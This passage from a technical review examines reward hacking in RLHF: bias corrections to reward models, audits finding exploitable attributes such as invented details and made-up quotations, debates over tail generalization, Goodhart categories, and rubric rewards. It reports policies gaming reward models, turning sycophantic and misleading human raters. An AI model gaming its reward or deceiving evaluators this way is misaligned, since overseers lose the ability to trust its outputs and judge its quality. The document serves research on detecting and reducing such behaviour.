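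The probe did better overall. It moved the correlation toward zero for all five reward models on the general instructions and improved the win rate for four of them. The exception was AllenAI's model, which originally had a slight preference for shorter answers. Almost eliminating that preference produced the worst win rate in the table, so the preference may have been useful.

Three of the paper's five authors also developed the probe, so they were comparing their own method with a competitor's. They used the curve's default setting for every reward model, as its developers had done, although the developers report that a stronger correction worked better on one benchmark. Most of the changes in win rate are also small. The test shows that a correction can pass its own check and still fail. It doesn't show that one bias replaced another, because it tracked only length and not confidence,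 agreement or other features.

### Corrections that improved policies

The paper also surveys 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and concludes that none reports enough to establish a real fix. Five, including the two corrections in the re-test, show lower quality in at least one setting. Another twelve report better policies but track few or none of the other features that might have changed. The remaining thirteen do not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality. None of the 30 measured a trained policy's confidence. Some corrections may therefore have shifted bias to other features undetected, but these gaps are not evidence that the corrections failed.

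Several corrections did hold up under optimization, at least by the measures their developers used. According to the survey:

- When Huang and colleagues used their calibrated rewards to train policies with DPO, the length-controlled win rate rose by about 9.5 points for two Llama versions and about 7 for two Gemma versions, compared with uncalibrated rewards.
- Kim and colleagues trained a reward model on rewritten answers that separate content from length. After PPO, the policy's length-controlled win rate was 37%, compared with 19% under the ordinary reward model, and its answers were shorter.
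- A method called RRM adds training pairs in which an answer to the right prompt beats an answer written for another prompt. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 33% to 52% under DPO, again with shorter answers.

These judges compared whole answers, so a new bias that made the answers much worse should have lowered the win rates. It could still go undetected if the judge shared it, for example by preferring confident wording to an honest statement of doubt. The length-penalty experiment also shows the risk of relying on a single measure, since multiple-choice accuracy did not reflect the fall in trivia accuracy. Most of the gains are reported without uncertainty estimates, and Kim's and RRM's each come from a single base model.

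Not all credit for length needs to be removed, and another method in the survey keeps some of it on prompts that call for detail. A policy trained with this method using PPO gave shorter answers on average than an ordinary policy (228 tokens against 261), but GPT-4o still preferred them by 37% to 28%. The same researchers also tested a reward model trained on data balanced by length. Its policy lost to the ordinary one by 45% to 25% and gave shorter answers than it had before reinforcement learning.

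### Correcting several biases together

Correcting one feature can move another, and correcting several at once can also have side effects. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) corrects several by changing the weight of each training pair. With three targets, this method raised a reward model's accuracy by 14.2 points on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the less appealing style. But accuracy fell sharply on a test of whether the model prefers a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal, by as much as 44 points according to *Reward Bias Substitution*. The method had reduced the weight of training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal.

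With fifteen targets, the gain on the hard cases was smaller, at 10.2 points. *Patterning in Practice* describes the resulting change to the training data as more subtle and less closely tied to length. This result comes from an audit with no trained policy. It shows that a benchmark can detect a displaced bias if it happens to test the right feature, since the proof rules out only a general guarantee of detection.

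*BiasReducer* (2026) combines separate corrections for several attributes. On average, this gave better preference accuracy than choosing a single correction. The paper also trains two small policies with GRPO against both the original and the corrected reward model.

Any such method still needs a list of biases, which may be incomplete. Zifan Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy searched for biases in the Skywork reward model used in the length-penalty experiment. They rewrote answers to change one attribute at a time while keeping the length the same. Of 17 candidate attributes, 10 raised the reward model's score even though another language model judged that they made answers worse. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. Lamparth's team tracked none of these attributes, so their policies could have drifted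 toward them too.

Beigi and colleagues try to avoid relying on a fixed list of biases. One policy searches for ways to exploit the reward model, while a second model, the auditor, learns to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal representation. During ordinary training, the auditor then reduces the reward for responses that look like exploits. An auditor trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits on others. A policy trained to game coding problems also became more sycophantic, even though it was not directly rewarded for sycophancy. The auditor may therefore recognize something that different exploits have in common, but it still learns from the exploits that the first policy finds.

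## Is reward hacking a failure of generalization in the tail?

Researchers often attribute reward hacking to the reward model failing to generalize in the tail. This explanation is ambiguous because "tail" has at least three meanings here and "generalize" can refer to either of two models.

### Three meanings of "tail"

"The tail" can mean responses that are rare in the preference data, responses with the highest learned reward, or responses on which the reward model makes an extremely large error. The table gives three invented answers to the question of how long cooked rice keeps, scored on a scale where an average answer gets 0 and most answers fall between −2 and 2.

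| Answer | True quality | Learned reward | Rare in the data | Among the highest rewards | Extreme error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice written as a sea shanty | 0.3 | 0.2 | Yes | No | No |
| Correct advice in five tidy bullet points | 2.2 | 2.6 | No | Yes | No |
| A plain, confident paragraph saying rice keeps for a week on the counter | −9 | 0.5 | No | No | Yes |

The reward model happens to score the sea shanty about rice about right, although raters have never seen one. It overrates the bulleted answer only slightly, and raters have compared thousands of answers in that format. The third answer is wrong and could make someone ill, but it looks like many other short, confident answers in the data, including some whose errors the raters missed.

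A meaningless string with a score of 20 would belong to all three tails, which may be why people use "tail" loosely. But strong optimization favors the highest learned rewards whatever caused them, so we learn little about the cause from finding hacked responses among them. We also need to know whether raters had seen similar responses and how large the errors were. Under weak optimization, the drift depends on the covariance across all the reference policy's responses, so it doesn't have to involve a tail.

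*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) is about extremely large errors. It models a measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, optimizing the measure does little damage. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the measure's top values. Kwa and colleagues' theorems also concern heavy tails, though the reward models they tested gave mostly light-tailed scores.

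### Which model fails to generalize?

Zhao describes reward hacking as a distribution shift in which optimization relies on the learned reward where the preference data barely constrains it. Zhao's "reward-model generalization gap" is the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on responses like those in its training data and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's responses.

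One argument for this view is that possible texts vastly outnumber labelled responses, so a function fitted to the labels will probably score some unseen text above any good answer. Image classifiers have a similar weakness, since an image optimized to maximize a classifier's "dog" score often doesn't look like a dog to people. Ordinary training is unlikely to sample such a high-scoring text, but a policy that could reason about its reward model might work out an exploit before ever producing it, in which case labels on its earlier responses would not prevent it.

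Lambert takes the opposite view in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. He writes that overoptimization "isn't a generalization problem, but a measurement/metric problem," because an overoptimized policy, unlike an overfitted one, keeps earning higher rewards on held-out prompts too.

These two positions are mostly about different models. Suppose a policy learns to end every answer with a paragraph of reassurance, and the reward model overrates such paragraphs because raters never compared any. The policy has generalized well, since it earns high rewards on prompts that weren't in its training data, but the reward model has mispredicted how raters would judge a new kind of response, so it has generalized badly. Lambert's test would not detect the reward model's error because it uses that model's own scores.

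Lambert's lecture also allows for failures of the reward model. It attributes the extra reward to regions of the reward model that don't correspond to real use, and mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because of quirks in the reward model's training. It also lists three sources of error from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, one of Gao's coauthors. The reward model may be unable to fit the preferences exactly, it may overfit its training data (a failure to generalize in the ordinary sense), and the policy may train too hard against it.

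Reward hacking is better described as a measurement problem when the labels are wrong. If raters prefer false answers and the reward model correctly predicts that preference for new answers, it has generalized well from bad data. Shapira and colleagues see sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modeling.

### Why low average error is not enough

A reward model can also lead to a bad policy without becoming less accurate on any particular kind of response. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that limiting a reward model's expected error does not in general guarantee low regret, where regret is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one available.

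An average error weights each response by how often it appears in the test data, and optimization changes those weights. Let $e$ be the reward model's error, and suppose that no response is more than $M$ times as likely under the policy as in the test data. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| \;\le\; M\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}|e|$$

If the test responses come from the reference policy, $M$ is at most 16 for best-of-16. A reward model with an average error of 0.01 on those responses then has an average error of at most 0.16 on the selected ones. Under exponential reweighting, $M$ can be very large, as in the earlier example of a one-in-a-million exploit. If the policy can produce responses that the test data never contains, no finite $M$ exists, so the inequality doesn't bound the error.

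A reward model's low average error on test data is reassuring only if the policy's responses stay close to that data. However, a good policy doesn't require low error everywhere, because errors on responses that score too low to be selected do little harm.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that accuracy matters most at the top of the reward range. In their theorem, true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among the reference policy's responses, so an answer with a quality of 0.9 is better than 90% of them. The learned reward has the same spread but may put the responses in a different order. If $q(t)$ is the true quality of the response with learned reward $t$, the optimal policy's average quality is

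$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(t)\,e^{t/\beta}\,dt}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt}$$

The policy's KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, whatever errors the reward model makes. As $\beta$ falls, the exponential weight shifts toward high scores, and the top tenth of learned rewards gets 63% of the weight at $1/\beta = 10$ and 95% at $1/\beta = 30$. The researchers conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region. In their calculations, a reward model that ranks the top 10% correctly soon gives nearly optimal results, even if it misjudges everything else.

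"High-reward" can mean high true quality or high learned reward, and the difference matters. The table applies the theorem's formula to two kinds of error. In the first, which the paper also considers, the reward model reverses the order of the best 10% of responses. In the second, it gives the worst 1% the highest scores and ranks the rest correctly. The reference policy's average quality is 0.5.

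| $1/\beta$ | KL (nats) | No errors | Best 10% in reverse order | Worst 1% scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.37 |

If the reward model confuses excellent answers with merely good ones, the policy improves less but still ends up better than about 90% of the reference responses. The formula supports the claim that errors among the highest learned rewards matter most. But the policy becomes worse than the reference policy only if those rewards go to bad answers, which is a much bigger mistake than failing to distinguish excellent from good.

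The theorem also assumes that the learned reward depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score. A reward model that prefers the longer of two equally good answers violates this assumption. The theorem therefore can't explain why a policy drifts toward length or lists.

### Rubrics built from strong answers

A reward model needs examples of excellent answers to learn to rank them, but the policy rarely produces any before training. Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models and used them to write rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt. A language model checks an answer against the criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The researchers hoped that explicit criteria would keep the reward from depending on irrelevant features of the stronger models' writing.

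GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from the prompt alone. It then compared the two highest-scoring answers and revised the criteria to reflect their differences. In one medical case, both answers identified a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and tied at 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added criteria such as recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

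The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on health questions. The table gives its win rate against Qwen3-8B, as judged by GPT-4.1, and its score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from 16 leading models. The last two columns show how often the rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preferences on training prompts, for pairs of stronger answers and pairs of weaker ones.

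| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Agreement, stronger answers | Agreement, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Revised with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Revised with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Revised with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Revised with four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

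The row for one great pair is the best evidence for the paper's thesis. Compared with the initial rubric, agreement rose by 5.5 points on the stronger answers and hardly changed on the weaker ones, and the policy improved on both measures. The last row fits less well, because the policy improved again while agreement on the stronger answers fell slightly. But with 1,000 prompts, a difference of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance. The agreement rates look low partly because ties count as errors.

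The experiment doesn't separate two of the meanings of "tail". The stronger answers came from Qwen3-8B and the weaker ones from the untrained policy, so the stronger answers were both better and less typical of that policy. The HealthBench gains are more convincing than the win rates, which can't be used to detect mistakes in GPT-4.1's preferences because GPT-4.1, by design, both wrote the rubrics and judged the results.

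An ordinary reward model trained on GPT-4.1's preferences benefited less from strong answers. Training it on pairs of the untrained policy's own answers led to a win rate of 26.8%. Adding an equal number of pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score stayed at about 0.303. The researchers suspect that the extra pairs taught superficial features that appeal to an AI judge. The rubric written from the prompt alone led to a lower win rate than either reward model, so explicit criteria were not enough by themselves.

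In longer runs, the better rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in a separate experiment. A policy trained with rubrics on medical prompts peaked at a gold score of 31.2% on HealthBench's hard questions around step 240. Its gold score then fell, while its rubric reward score kept rising to 72%.

### Sorting the errors

In the online discussion of Gao and colleagues' paper, Leo Gao, posting as leogao, named three gaps between what people want and what a policy learns:

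- The intent–data gap is the difference between what people want and what their labels express. A reader who approves a convincing wrong argument contributes to it.
- The data–reward model gap arises when the reward model doesn't capture the labels correctly, as when it penalizes hedging far more than raters do.
- The train–test gap arises when the reward model becomes less accurate on responses unlike its training data, such as summaries twice as long as any that raters compared.

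The systematic-bias explanation covers the first two gaps and the sparse-data explanation covers the third. A gold-model simulation leaves out the intent–data gap. According to the original post, that gap plausibly contains most of the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should do. Gao thinks regularization, such as a KL penalty, helps a lot but can't fully solve the problem, because it fails when the data is wrong or when the simplest rule that fits the data is a bad one.

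*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts errors into four categories by how they arise. Each category has a plausible counterpart in RLHF, though none was designed for it.

| Goodhart effect | How it arises | Possible example in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise | The highest-scoring of 16 answers is partly just lucky |
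| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds | Extra length stops improving a summary |
| Causal | Changing the measure doesn't change the goal, although the two were correlated | Informative answers are long, so the policy adds padding |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the measure | A policy deliberately deceives its raters |

Any imperfect measure produces the regressional effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls the regressional effect the easiest to deal with because one can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much of a high score is noise. It compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the system's behavior can change sharply.

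Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal effects into two kinds. In the first, a simplified rule may fit the observed range well and fail beyond it, as when someone fits a straight line to the start of a curve. In the second, the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. More data from the original range could improve the fitted curve but would not reveal what happens past the gauge's limit.

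Gao and colleagues expected causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their experiments. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their formulas might fail for models capable of them. The policies that misled the readers in Wen and colleagues' study behaved as an adversary might, but they could have learned this behavior by repeating whatever earned a reward. The categories also overlap. When a commenter doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly, Gao replied that some regressional errors do and that the rest are "a bit blurry".

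The gaps classify errors by where they enter the process, and the Goodhart effects classify them by how optimization makes them worse. For example, raters may prefer confident answers because confident answers are more often correct. This error enters through the labels, and optimization makes it worse through the causal Goodhart effect when the policy learns to sound confident without becoming more accurate.

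### What each explanation predicts

If these explanations differ in practice, they should imply different results for the remedies researchers have tried. The table compares sparse data, systematic bias, and the view that the reward model mainly misranks the best answers.

| Remedy | Sparse data | Systematic bias | Poor ranking of the best answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Large gain | Shared bias remains | Gain only if the members disagree about the best answers | Eisenstein and colleagues: better scores, but lists, length and copying still increased |
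| More labels of the same kind | Slow gain, since few labels fill the gaps | No gain if raters share the bias | Slow gain, since few answers are excellent | Gao and colleagues: higher gold scores, in a simulation without rater bias |
| Fresh labels on the policy's responses | Large gain | No gain, or faster drift, if raters share the bias | Large gain once the policy gives excellent answers | Bai and colleagues: crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with fresher data |
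| Correcting a known bias | Little effect | Less of that feature and better answers | Little effect | *Reward Bias Substitution*: some policies improved, but a strong length penalty reduced accuracy |
| Stronger KL penalty | Less harm, if the labels cover the reference policy's responses | Less drift, usually in the same direction | Less harm but also less improvement | Gao and colleagues: no change in the gold score at a given KL divergence |

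The ensemble result is hardest to reconcile with a single explanation, because averaging removed some of the harm and left the rest.

A gain from fresh labels is weaker evidence than it seems, because sparse data, poor ranking of the best answers, and systematic bias that the raters don't share all predict it. For example, a reward model that overrates padding more than its raters do would improve if it saw more padded answers lose. Fresh labels would be useless only if the bias were in the labels, which Wen and colleagues' results suggest can happen.

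Successful bias corrections are evidence against explaining reward hacking by sparse data alone, because they improved some policies without new human labels. Failed corrections are harder to interpret because they have several possible causes. The KL result barely distinguishes between the explanations, because keeping a policy close to its starting point limits every kind of error.

### A combined explanation

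The evidence suggests that bias in the reward model sets the direction of the drift, and extrapolation lets the drift continue past the training data. The reward model slightly overvalues a feature on familiar responses, so the policy produces more of it. Eventually the policy's responses contain more of the feature than any response the raters compared, and the reward model still scores them higher for it when people would not.

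The two contributions can be measured separately. Sort responses into kinds, such as padded and unpadded. Let $D_k$ and $P_k$ be the shares of kind $k$ among the labelled responses and the policy's responses, and let $e^D_k$ and $e^P_k$ be the reward model's average errors on them. The average error then rises by

$$\bar e_P - \bar e_D = \sum_k (P_k - D_k)\,e^D_k \;+\; \sum_k P_k\,(e^P_k - e^D_k)$$

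The first sum is the effect of producing more of the kinds of output the reward model already overrated. The second is the effect of larger errors within each kind, which would include errors of extrapolation.

For example, suppose 20% of labelled answers are padded, and the reward model overrates them by 0.5 points but scores unpadded answers correctly. After training, 80% of the policy's answers are padded, and they are so long that the reward model overrates them by 1.5 points. The average error has risen by 1.1 points, from 0.1 to 1.2. The original bias, which would have started the drift, accounts for 0.3 of that increase, and extrapolation to longer answers accounts for the other 0.8.

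No experiment described so far measured both sums, but several fit the account. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, covariances on ordinary samples predicted the direction of drift in formatting and length. This supports the account's claim about direction, although the covariances would predict the drift just as well if the reward were accurate. Park and colleagues' summaries grew to twice the average length of the labelled ones, which supports the claim about extrapolation.

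Other results don't fit this account. Preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores, yet Leng and colleagues' reward models consistently favored high ones, so extrapolation may have determined the direction too. Wen and colleagues' readers approved wrong arguments that they had in front of them, so that harm didn't require a reward model to extrapolate. Zhao and colleagues' length curve flattened for long answers, but under this account the reward model should keep giving credit for extra length. Shapira and colleagues point out that under strong pressure, a few responses with very high rewards can reverse the direction the average reward suggests.

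The combined account is therefore plausible for length in summaries, and perhaps for lists, but it isn't a general law. It also risks being too flexible, because the way it explains an unfamiliar response depends on how the categories are drawn. The response can count as another example of a broad, familiar category, which increases the first sum, or as a new, narrow category with no labelled examples from which to calculate $e^D_k$. To test the account, researchers would have to choose the categories before training and then check its predictions.

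If the reward model's biases on ordinary responses determine the direction of drift, the features it overvalues in those responses should increase more often during training than other features. To test this, researchers could use careful human judgments of ordinary responses to estimate, before training, how the reward model's errors vary with each feature. They would have to account for features that increase only because they accompany something else the reward model favors.

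Another test would be to keep the policy within the range that raters had compared, for instance by rejecting any answer longer than 95% of the labelled ones. If extrapolation causes most of the decline in quality, quality should fall much less than in an unrestricted run. An equally large decline would refute that explanation for length, provided the policy hadn't moved out of range on some other feature.

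Researchers could also add labels only for responses beyond the original range. The account predicts that the policy would still start to drift in the same direction but stop near the edge of that range. If the policy didn't start to drift that way, the direction must have come from extrapolation. If it drifted as far as before, and the reward model had learned the new labels correctly, the raters themselves preferred the extreme responses.
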